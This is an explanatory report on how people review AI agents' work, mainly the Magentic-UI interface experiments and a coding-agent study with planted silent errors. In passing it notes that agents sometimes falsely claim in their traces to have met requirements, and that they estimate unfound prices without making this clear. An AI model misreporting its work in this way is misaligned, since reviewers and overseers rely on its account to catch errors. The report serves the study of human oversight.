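# Why people miss errors when reviewing AI agents' work, and what better interfaces change

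## What reviewing an agent's work involves and how error detection is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. Agents make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a reviewer, a person who checks whether the work is right. The reviewer may be whoever set the task or someone whose job is to check the agent's work. Some laws rely on this safeguard. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

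*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when they see a need, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Having a person in the process is therefore not enough. Reviewers cannot correct a mistake they have not noticed, so intervention depends on error detection.

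### What the reviewer receives

A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop as a person would. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had employees of a large technology firm ask such an agent how much two adults with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times a year. The agent ran inside Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft. The agent drafts a plan, which the user can edit, then searches, opens pages, reads prices and calculates the savings.

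The user gets several kinds of material from such a run. The result is the figure; in another task it might be a file or a filled shopping cart. The self-report is the agent's closing message about what it did. The trace is the record of the agent's plan, steps, stated reasons and screenshots. The user also sees an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse an action, before a step the agent could not undo, such as paying for the passes.

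A coding agent produces much the same kinds of material. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a web shop whose invoices show the wrong date for customers in other time zones. The agent reads the relevant files, edits some of them, runs the project's automated tests and returns the changed lines. In its self-report, it gives the cause of the bug and says that the tests pass. The trace lists the files it opened and the commands it ran, and approval prompts may appear before it installs a package or deletes something.

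In both cases the work can contain a silent error, a mistake that produces no failed test, warning or other visible sign. If the date fix fails in a situation that the tests don't cover, the developer sees only passed tests. Many silent errors start from an assumption, a choice the agent made that affects the result and that the user did not specify. The aquarium charges different prices on different days and has a separate rate for Washington State residents, so any single figure for the family's savings depends on a choice of day and rate, even if no one notices that choice.

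Review can happen after the run or during it. Afterwards, the reviewer has the whole trace and no time pressure, but any messages the agent sent or purchases it made have already gone through. During the run, a person can watch the live browser, answer approval prompts and take over the controls. This may prevent harm, but the person has to judge each step before seeing its consequences. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg makes a similar distinction between a person who approves the system's output ("in the loop") and one who monitors the process and can step in ("on the loop"). She notes that monitoring may cover every output or only a sample. In practice, one person moves between these roles. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running, do something else, and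 come back to review.

### Why checking was expected to be easier than doing

Many problems take longer to solve than to check. Finding an hour that suits eight people takes some searching, but confirming a proposed hour only requires a look at each person's calendar. Some of an agent's work is also quick to check. Another of the Magentic-UI tasks was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart, and a reviewer can tell whether the agent did so by looking at the cart. If all of an agent's work were like this, a reviewer could approve an afternoon's work in a few minutes.

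The expectation fails in a third task, in which the agent had to find all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site and save their names and links to a file. The reviewer can open each link to confirm that the listed recipe belongs there, but to check that the agent missed none, they have to go through the site, which is the task itself. The agent's assumptions are hard to check for a similar reason, because the reviewer has to think of an alternative that the result does not mention.

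Work that calls for judgement is even harder to check quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or a little under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. This is understandable, since checking a grade more or less requires grading the answer oneself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that when an agent's output is cumbersome to inspect, users either put less effort into checking it or spend longer checking than the task would have taken them.

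*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem long before AI agents, in process plants and flight decks where engineers had automated routine control and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Companies install such systems because they do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure they are doing it well. The operator must therefore know what correct behaviour looks like, which requires special training or displays. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. The operator's own skill also fades from lack of practice, and attention flags when little happens. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can copy down readings without taking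 them in. Bainbridge concluded that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

The parallel with agents is imperfect because someone reviewing a finished run can take as long as they like, and could often have done the task unaided. But Bainbridge described the need for a way to follow the machine's decisions, and a trace provides one. It helps only if the reviewer can follow it in less time than doing the task would take.

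### The four outcomes of a review

When a reviewer accepts or rejects an output, there are four possible outcomes. If the output is wrong, the reviewer can reject it (an error caught) or accept it (an error missed, also called overreliance). If the output is right, the reviewer can accept it (correct work accepted) or reject it (a false alarm).

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers judge to be wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they judge to be wrong. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that they judge correctly, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong.

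Accuracy can be a misleading measure of error detection. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who accepts all 100 without looking is 80% accurate but catches no errors. A second reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 correct outputs. That makes 12 + 72 = 84 right judgements, or 84%, which is only four points higher even though this reviewer caught more than half the errors. A third, more suspicious reviewer catches 16 errors but wrongly rejects 20 correct outputs, and so scores 16 + 60 = 76%, which is lower than the first reviewer's score.

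| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy, 20 of 100 wrong | Accuracy, 50 of 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Catches 12 of 20, rejects 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% | 84% | 75% |
| Catches 16 of 20, rejects 20 of 80 | 80% | 25% | 76% | 77.5% |

The last column keeps each reviewer's detection and false alarm rates fixed and changes only the base rate, which moves the suspicious reviewer from last place to first. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate. Even with it, accuracy gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, though they are seldom equally bad. A false alarm about the aquarium passes leads to a few minutes of rechecking, while a missed error in a payment loses the money.

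### Sensitivity and response bias

The second and third reviewers in the example differ less than they seem to. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, can show this. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each output looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects any output that looks wrong enough to pass a threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are for that reviewer. Response bias is the reviewer's general tendency to accept or reject outputs, which depends on where the threshold is.

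Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formula for sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime":

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The second reviewer's d' is z(0.6) − z(0.1) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. The third reviewer's is z(0.8) − z(0.25) = 0.84 + 0.67, or about 1.52, so the two tell correct work from errors about equally well. A d' of 0 means that a reviewer cannot tell correct work from errors.

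What separates the two is the threshold, which the criterion c measures:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

This gives 0.51 for the second reviewer, who clearly leans towards accepting, and −0.08 for the third, who is nearly neutral. Some papers count acceptance as the "yes" response, which reverses the sign. The main assumption behind both measures is that the two groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal spread, which simple accept-or-reject data cannot test.

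Reviewers who have trouble spotting errors need a different remedy from reviewers who are too reluctant to report them. Quality inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change in response bias, which training inspectors to spot faults would not address. Similarly, if reviewers catch more of an agent's errors with a new interface, the design may have made the errors easier to see, or it may only have made the reviewers warier, which a line of instructions might have done without a redesign. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed separating sensitivity from response bias when studying people who oversee AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that users of two decision aids can perform equally well while applying different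 thresholds.

Measuring accuracy also tends to favor reviewers who accept the agent's work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who can take or refuse an AI system's advice. In this model, when the system is more accurate than the person, leaning towards taking its advice improves the result. As agents improve, approving their work without careful checking will therefore score increasingly well on this measure, regardless of whether the remaining errors are caught.

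The detection rate alone can be just as misleading, because it doesn't count the correct work a reviewer rejects. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, rather than people, review restaurant recommendations. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the errors with or without a trace, but the strictest of them also rejected between 58% and 96% of the correct recommendations, and this share rose as the trace became more detailed.

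### Time, confidence and the limits of small studies

Reviewers' time and confidence need to be measured separately from their accuracy, because neither reliably indicates it. A review may be short because the reviewer found the decisive screenshot quickly or because the reviewer gave up early. Confidence may rise because the evidence is clearer or because more of it is on the screen. In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured all three. They timed each participant until the participant judged the output, then asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 7, and compared the judgement with the known answer.

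Reviewers' confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it closely matches how often they are right. Someone who claims to be 80% sure should be right about eight times in ten. Ratings on a seven-point scale do not translate into percentages, but they can still show whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If an interface raises confidence equally in both cases, the increase does not help reviewers decide what to recheck.

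To measure error detection, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they plant errors or pick runs with known faults. The resulting tests can differ from everyday review. In the Magentic-UI experiment, half the outputs were wrong and participants knew that their job was to judge correctness, unlike someone checking a usually reliable agent between meetings. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Chen and colleagues always kept the review that exposed the error visible, and they state that their results don't apply to concealed errors. Employers can't simply copy the high error rates of these experiments to keep people alert. Bainbridge called it a mistake to make a working system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

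Small samples also make d' hard to estimate for each person. The same experiment had 12 participants, each of whom judged two wrong outputs with each interface, so one person's detection rate could be only 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number of wrong outputs (with the same adjustment for false alarms), which turns two out of two into 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. With so few outputs per person, this correction strongly affects an individual's d', which therefore provides very little information.

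Researchers therefore usually compare averages across the group and report an effect size. One such measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores, with a correction that shrinks it slightly for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Because g has no units, researchers can use it to compare a difference in seconds with a difference in confidence ratings, but it doesn't show whether either difference matters in practice.

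Any such estimate would come out differently with another dozen people. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Loosely, the interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared accuracy under a new interface with accuracy under the standard one, g was 0.18 and the interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94. Effects in that range include the new interface making reviewers moderately worse and making them much better. The result therefore doesn't show a gain in accuracy, but it doesn't rule one out either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that their study did not have high power, meaning a high chance of detecting an effect of realistic size if one exists.

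## The Magentic-UI experiments: faster review without better error detection

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people review the work of Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents, and each session lasted an hour. The first study looked at how people checked the agent's work with the standard trace, and the second tried three ways of summarizing a run. The third compared the standard interface with a new one intended to help people find more errors in less time. Participants worked slightly faster with the new interface and were more confident in their judgements, but they caught the same number of errors with both. The paper came out as a preprint on 18 February 2026, and no later version with different figures has turned up.

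### What users missed in the standard trace

The standard trace follows the agent's plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a lead agent that drafts the plan and passes its steps to other agents, which browse the web, write code or handle files. Each step appears as a banner containing the agent's actions, and the banner folds up once the step is complete. To check the final answer, the user can reopen the banners, read the text and look at the screenshots, or ask a follow-up question in the chat.

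Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once: ordering the pizza, listing the tuna appetizers and working out the savings on aquarium passes. Among the attempts the agent completed, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong. The remaining attempts ran out of time or hit technical problems. The researchers scored leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else and rating four of the recipe lists "acceptable" rather than wrong.

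The aquarium task usually failed because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three worked out the correct answer. The error is easy to miss because a saving calculated from a guessed price looks the same as one calculated from a published price. To catch it, a participant had to find the step where the agent guessed, in a trace that several people found wordy and that could include repetitive screenshots.

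Participants missed other assumptions in the same way. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State. Magentic-UI had shown one of them a question about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them properly.

Participants varied widely in how much they checked. One went through the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at the results as they came in. Four focused on the final result instead of the trace, and four checked further only when something in the output looked wrong. Checking only when the output looks wrong saves effort, but it misses errors that leave the output looking normal.

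Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One realized that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, remarked that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Others did not see the error. A better display of evidence addresses that failure more directly than the failure to follow up on a doubt.

Participants did not dislike the interface. In what appears to be a report of the same study, Mozannar and colleagues give it a score of 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Eleven of the 12 participants did not find the system unnecessarily complex. The scale measures how easy a system is to operate, not whether its users notice a guessed price.

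### Three ways to summarize a run

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries, which differed mainly in how much of the agent's process they showed.

The Flowchart design showed the most detail. It drew the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows and framed any repeated action, such as looking up the reviews of six hikes. Clicking certain boxes opened the matching screenshots. The Citation design gave a short written justification of the answer, with a brief account of how the agent reached it. Names and actions in the text were underlined, and clicking them opened the supporting screenshots.

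The Specification design focused least on the agent's process. It listed the requirements an answer has to meet and ticked those the agent had fulfilled. If the user wants a train fare for a Friday, for example, one requirement is that the search covers only Friday trains. Below the requirements, it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership should be priced without guest privileges. Requirements can be written before the run starts, but many assumptions arise only when the agent faces a choice on a web page.

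The researchers prepared all of this by hand, including the yellow highlights on the screenshots. This is a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which people do behind the scenes what a finished system would do automatically. They followed the agent's account even where it was false, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, they ticked that requirement.

Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. Each participant reviewed three finished runs with each design, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct output. The tasks came from AssistantBench, a collection of web research questions with reference answers, and the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could always consult the full trace, and they could answer that the output was correct, incorrect, or that they didn't have enough information to tell.

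| Design | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Accuracy on correct outputs | Mean time, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Specification's clear lead over Flowchart may come from the tasks as much as from the designs, because each design had its own tasks and each of these percentages is based on two wrong outputs. One of Specification's two was the claim that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in Manhattan offers classes before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt before looking at any evidence. Flowchart's two were a list of family hikes in Yellowstone and a link to dog genome files, neither of which looks implausible at first sight.

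The scoring was also uneven. During the study the researchers realized that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer to some tasks, and counted it as correct for those. They accepted it for both of the wrong outputs under Citation but for only one of the two under each of the other designs. These figures gave the researchers a reason to develop Specification further, but they don't show that it improves error detection.

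Reviewing with Specification also took longer, at 8.7 minutes per output, over two minutes more than with the other designs. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them to do themselves. Their estimates for the Specification tasks averaged 7.1 minutes, so reviewing appeared to save no time. The comparison is rough because the review times include thinking aloud and typing answers, and the estimate scale stopped at "10+".

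Participants probably spent part of the extra time matching the checklist to what the agent had done. They went back to the original trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. One complained that the context was "very torn apart". Participants' rankings are consistent with this. On average, they liked the original Magentic-UI trace least of the four displays, but the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first.

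### Accepting an answer because the process looks reasonable

Participants wanted to see the process, but it often misled them. The most common justification for accepting a wrong output, given by six of the 12 participants, was that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that they could follow a similar process themselves. Another found it logical that the agent had started with a particular website and its directory of people.

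A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow a sound plan and still get a step wrong. Suppose it has to compare the prices of two museum passes. It opens the museum's site, finds the price page, reads both prices and subtracts one from the other. If it reads the student price instead of the adult price, the sequence of steps is the same as in a correct run, so a flowchart of that sequence wouldn't show the reviewer the error.

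An outline of the agent's steps seems to help reviewers notice missing steps more than badly executed ones, though the study was too small to compare the two kinds of error directly. One participant correctly rejected an output because the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, which the task required. Six participants used the agent's process at least once to find an error or a gap.

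Evidence on the screen could have the same effect. Four participants justified accepting a wrong output by pointing to the supporting material, and one said it covered all the criteria they could think of. If neither the agent nor the reviewer has thought of a criterion, the reviewer can't see from this material that it is missing. Several participants also missed information while believing they had checked thoroughly, or did not open all the screenshots behind a claim.

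Participants asked to see what the agent had not found and which other paths it could have taken, information the trace usually leaves out. One preferred Specification because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other designs suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". Several praised the listed assumptions, and two used them to find errors.

### The combined interface

The third study's interface kept the requirements and assumptions but attached them to the full trace, so that reviewers could see where each one came from.

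From top to bottom, the interface showed the task, the trace, the agent's output and a short summary in the Citation style. The requirements were listed below the summary, each with a brief explanation and one of three marks: a green tick if the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The second study had shown why unknown and contradicted requirements need separate marks, since failing to find a museum's opening hours is different from finding that the museum is closed. The assumptions were in a separate list below, also with explanations. Each list had a count of its items at the top.

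Each requirement or assumption had icons beside it for the related screenshots, passages of text or pieces of code. Selecting an icon scrolled the trace to that item and highlighted the relevant words and part of the screenshot. The links also led from a highlight back to the list. Reviewers could magnify a screenshot or open the website it came from. In principle, someone who doubted a price could click on the requirement it belonged to, see the price on the page and open the live site to confirm it, without reading the steps in between.

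The comparison interface reproduced the standard Magentic-UI trace with all its text and screenshots, plus the magnifier. It had no chat and no live browser view, because participants were to imagine returning to a task the agent had already completed.

Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with each interface, and two of each four were wrong. The researchers balanced which group of tasks went with which interface and in what order. This avoided a problem in the second study, where each design had its own tasks. The agent now ran on GPT-5. The wrong outputs included the name of the wrong mutual fund, an incomplete list of Apple board members, and savings of $195 on passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the reference answer was $265.

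Participants could use a web browser freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, and the researcher gently reminded anyone who overlooked it, but participants could still finish their review. They had to answer yes or no when asked whether the result was correct. Again, the researchers made the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had falsely claimed to meet it.

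### The same number of errors caught

Average accuracy was 72.9% with the standard interface and 77.1% with the new one. This difference corresponds to the effect size of 0.18 discussed earlier, which had a wide interval. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new interface did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

The counts behind these averages are more informative, but the paper gives only percentages and means, so the counts in the next table are calculated from those. There were 48 judgements per interface, half of them on wrong outputs. An accuracy of 72.9% is 35 out of 48, and 77.1% is 37 out of 48. For false alarms with the standard interface, the paper reports a mean confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. It reports no false alarms with the new interface. The remaining counts follow by subtraction, and the full set reproduces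 the published overall averages for time and confidence.

| Outcome | Judgements, standard → new | Mean seconds, standard → new | Mean confidence (1–7), standard → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error caught | 13 → 13 | 271 → 230 | 3.54 → 4.23 |
| Error missed | 11 → 11 | 252 → 234 | 3.64 → 4.82 |
| Correct work accepted | 22 → 24 | 208 → 211 | 5.05 → 4.71 |
| False alarm | 2 → 0 | 151 → none | 1.50 → none |
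| All | 48 → 48 | 233 → 221 | 4.17 → 4.60 |

Reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs (54%) with each interface. They were more accurate overall with the new interface only because they marked two correct outputs as wrong with the standard one and none with the new one. They were nearly guessing both times, rating their confidence 1 and 2 on a scale where 1 means "not at all confident". If two such errors were spread at random among the 48 judgements of correct outputs, both would fall on the standard interface about a quarter of the time.

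Signal detection measures would be misleading here because they would show a considerable gain in sensitivity that depends entirely on the same two judgements. With all participants pooled and the usual correction for small counts applied, d' rises from about 1.4 to about 2.2.

Participants leaned towards accepting outputs with both interfaces. With each interface, only 24 of the 48 outputs were correct, but participants accepted 33 with the standard interface and 35 with the new one. They knew that their job was to judge correctness, so forgetting to check does not fully explain this tendency.

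The detection rates were identical, but the sample was too small to show that the interface has no effect on detection. With 24 judgements of wrong outputs per interface, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement, such as a rise in detection from 54% to 70%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about 140 judgements of wrong outputs per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level. If each participant again judged two wrong outputs per interface, that would take 70 participants instead of 12. The estimate is approximate because the formula treats all judgements as independent, whereas here each person judged several outputs and the same four wrong outputs were reused.

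*HANSEL* (2026) tested another interface for checking web agents, with similarly inconclusive results. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Where the time went

The claim that the interface made review faster is also less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The average time per output fell by 5%, from 233 to 221 seconds (effect size −0.29, interval −1.95 to 1.26). For errors that participants caught, it fell by 15%, from 271 to 230 seconds (effect size −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no saving in time. The interface probably did help participants catch errors faster, but the evidence for this consists of 13 judgements with each interface.

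The new interface saved time only on wrong outputs. On correct ones, the average time rose from 204 to 211 seconds, counting the two false alarms. Outside the laboratory, most outputs may well be correct, and if these averages held exactly, the interface would save time overall only where more than about one output in five was wrong. The averages are too uncertain for that threshold to mean much, but they show that a time saving measured with half the outputs wrong may not carry over to a reliable agent.

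The time limit probably shortened some of the longest reviews. Participants using the standard interface took 271 seconds on average to catch an error, close to the five minutes after which the timer turned red. If the shortened reviews were mostly with the standard interface, the new one saves more time than the experiment measured. The limit may also have stopped some people before they found an error.

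Participants' comments were consistent with a modest improvement in navigation. Six appreciated help getting through large amounts of information. One found the highlights especially helpful, having struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot with the standard interface. But five still found the amount to verify overwhelming, and six said the interface took some learning. Most ignored the short summary. Everyone used the text of the trace at some point, compared with half of the participants in the previous study, so linking the checklist to the trace brought people back to the agent's detailed record, but it did not lead them to catch more errors.

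### Confidence rose where participants were wrong

Average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60, with an effect size of 0.56 and a very wide interval (−1.19 to 2.51). It rose most when participants missed an error, from 3.64 (below "moderately confident") to 4.82 (nearly "quite confident"). The effect size for those cases was 0.85, with an interval that just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88).

Nearly all of the added confidence was in judgements of wrong outputs, and almost half of those judgements were mistaken. Average confidence rose from 3.58 to 4.50 across the 24 wrong outputs but barely changed across the 24 correct ones, going from 4.75 to 4.71. (These averages are also calculated from the published ones.)

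With the standard interface, participants who accepted an output were much more confident when it was correct (5.05 on average) than when it was wrong (3.64). That difference disappeared with the new interface, where confidence averaged 4.71 for correct outputs and 4.82 for wrong ones. Participants could no longer use their own doubts to tell which outputs needed a second look.

The result deserves some caution because each average for missed errors is based on 11 ratings, some of them from the same people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report nine intervals for their comparisons, and with that many, one could easily barely exclude zero by chance. They call for a finer measure of confidence than a seven-point scale and leave open whether higher confidence would lead to worse decisions.

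### Why detection may not have improved

The researchers suggest the green ticks as one explanation for the extra confidence. The ticks repeated the agent's claims, including false ones, in the most visible part of the display. A reviewer who thought they came from an independent check would have had good reason to feel reassured. Six participants said they relied heavily on the requirements. One was more sceptical and noted that a tick makes the system look "100% confident" whatever the evidence.

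The confidence ratings only partly fit this explanation. If ticks simply reassure people, they should also have raised confidence in correct outputs, but they did not. Wrong runs may contain signs of trouble, such as repeated searches or a source that doesn't quite fit, that made people uneasy when they read the plain trace. The tidy checklist may have drawn attention away from those signs. The experiment can't confirm this because it introduced the ticks together with the highlights, links and assumptions. Testing the same interface with and without ticks would help, as would testing marks from a checker that does not rely on the agent's account.

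Only two participants in the third study used the "reasonable process" explanation to justify accepting a wrong output, compared with six in the second. Part of the drop may be because participants no longer had to think aloud. One of the two extended the explanation to the new elements, judging the results correct because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Sensible requirements show that the agent understood the task, but its results may still not meet them.

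Participants also checked what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 went over parts with a clear right answer, such as calculations, and four compared screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere in the run. A correct calculation still gives the wrong saving if the agent started from the wrong prices. Completeness was even harder to check, and on at least one task every participant felt that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. One said that they were trusting the agent to have done a complete search and could verify only individual facts. Links from claims to their sources make individual facts quicker to verify, but they can't lead reviewers to pages that the agent never opened.

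The researchers' third explanation is that many participants used the web browser to do the task themselves, which they could do with either interface. If they caught most errors that way, the interface would have made little difference. This would explain the equal detection rates, but not the rise in confidence on wrong outputs. Redoing the task also didn't make review reliable, since participants still missed 11 of 24 errors with each interface. Some may have run short of time, and others may have made the same mistake as the agent.

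The interface could help or hurt reviewers in everyday use. Several participants said they would put less effort into low-stakes tasks. People who never open the browser depend more on what the interface shows them, so they might gain more from good links and highlights, but they would also be more exposed to false ticks. An experiment in which everyone is free to redo the task can't show which effect would be stronger.

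### When the standard of correctness changes

All of these figures are based on scoring each output as either right or wrong, but participants often didn't see outputs that way. In the first study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". A scorer who wanted the full list would count this as a missed error, even though the participant had seen the gap and decided it didn't matter.

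Five participants also changed their goal after seeing part or all of the result, for example by adding dishes to an order once they saw the menu. Others wanted a different format from the one they had asked for. When the pizza restaurant's site caused trouble, one participant asked for a table comparing several vendors. An output can therefore meet the original request but no longer be what the user wants when they review it.

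People can disagree about how to carry out the same request. Three participants in the first study noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day, but they differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that in the tasks they used, the benchmark's reference answers followed the easiest path on such questions. In a task about shipping prices, for instance, the reference answer used a non-residential address, because a residential one would have meant ticking a box. The agent behaved similarly. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State, but on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed the opposite.

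Some false alarms may therefore be reasonable. A participant who rejects the children's museum answer of $61 because their own family lives in Oregon has spotted a real assumption, but the scoring counts the rejection as a mistake. In the third study, three participants disagreed with assumptions that the interface listed and would have chosen others for their own purposes, but the form let them answer only "yes" or "no". Three participants asked for a way to edit the requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes, which would let a reviewer correct an unsuitable choice without deciding whether it is an error.

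## Where a review fails, from first look to caught error

The Magentic-UI experiments recorded whether participants judged an output correctly, but not where in the review a wrong judgement arose. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have checked nothing, checked a part of the work that was fine, or misread decisive evidence on the screen. An interface that solves one of these problems may do nothing for the others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people closely enough to tell such cases apart. In most of the failed reviews, the researchers saw no sign that the participant had tested or asked about anything specific to the task.

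### Six tasks with a coding agent

Participants, all with at least basic Python skills, used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that builds class rosters from check-in scans. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error in two, and contained an obvious error in the other two, such as returning an empty list. The order varied between participants.

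Before submitting a function, participants had to get it to pass a set of automated tests, called pre-merge checks, whose contents they could not see. The obvious errors made the checks fail, and a comment then pointed out the problem, but the silent errors passed. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement, so they had a reason to look further. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reopen the requirements or question the agent.

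Participants succeeded if the function they handed in no longer contained the error, whereas those in the Magentic-UI study gave a verdict on the output. Of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28 (39%). They recognized another four but failed to repair them, so the detection rate was 45%. That is a little below the 54% (13 of 24) in the Magentic-UI study, though the tasks have little in common.

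### Generic and targeted checks

One function had to calculate what each member owes from a list of charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's version mistakenly ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. The amounts below are invented to show which tests reveal the error.

| Test input | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
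|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $15 refunded | $25 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its code, might not expose the error. A reviewer could apply these generic checks to any task without thinking about what might be wrong with this one. The test with a cancelled charge targets a real requirement, but one that the code handles correctly. Only a test with a refund gives a wrong total. A refund equal to the charge works best because the reviewer knows without calculating that the member owes nothing, so $40 is plainly wrong. With the $15 refund, a reviewer who hasn't worked out the answer in advance might find $40 plausible.

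Research on software testing describes the same problem more formally. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), a test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault makes some value inside the program wrong, that wrong value affects the output, and the test compares the affected output with the right answer. When people test by hand, they have to make that comparison themselves. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) points out that a test can pass even when most of the result is wrong, if the tester looks only at the part that is right.

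Running the faulty code often doesn't reveal the error. Another function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but the agent's version also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. A test with any two classes in one room runs the faulty comparison, but the result is wrong only if the classes are back to back. One participant in 12 fixed this error, whereas nine in 12 fixed the billing error. Part of the reason may be that a reviewer who checks each kind of charge will come to refunds, but has to think of back-to-back classes unprompted.

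People also tend not to look for such cases. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that software testers design and run more tests that confirm the expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure.

### Where the errors got through

Dissanayake and colleagues used session logs, participants' messages to the agent, and the test inputs participants wrote to reconstruct how far each review got. Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks, with one silent error in each round. Some counts in the table were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

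| How the review ended | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fixed: pre-merge checks only | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Not fixed: generic checks only | 14 | 9 | 23 |
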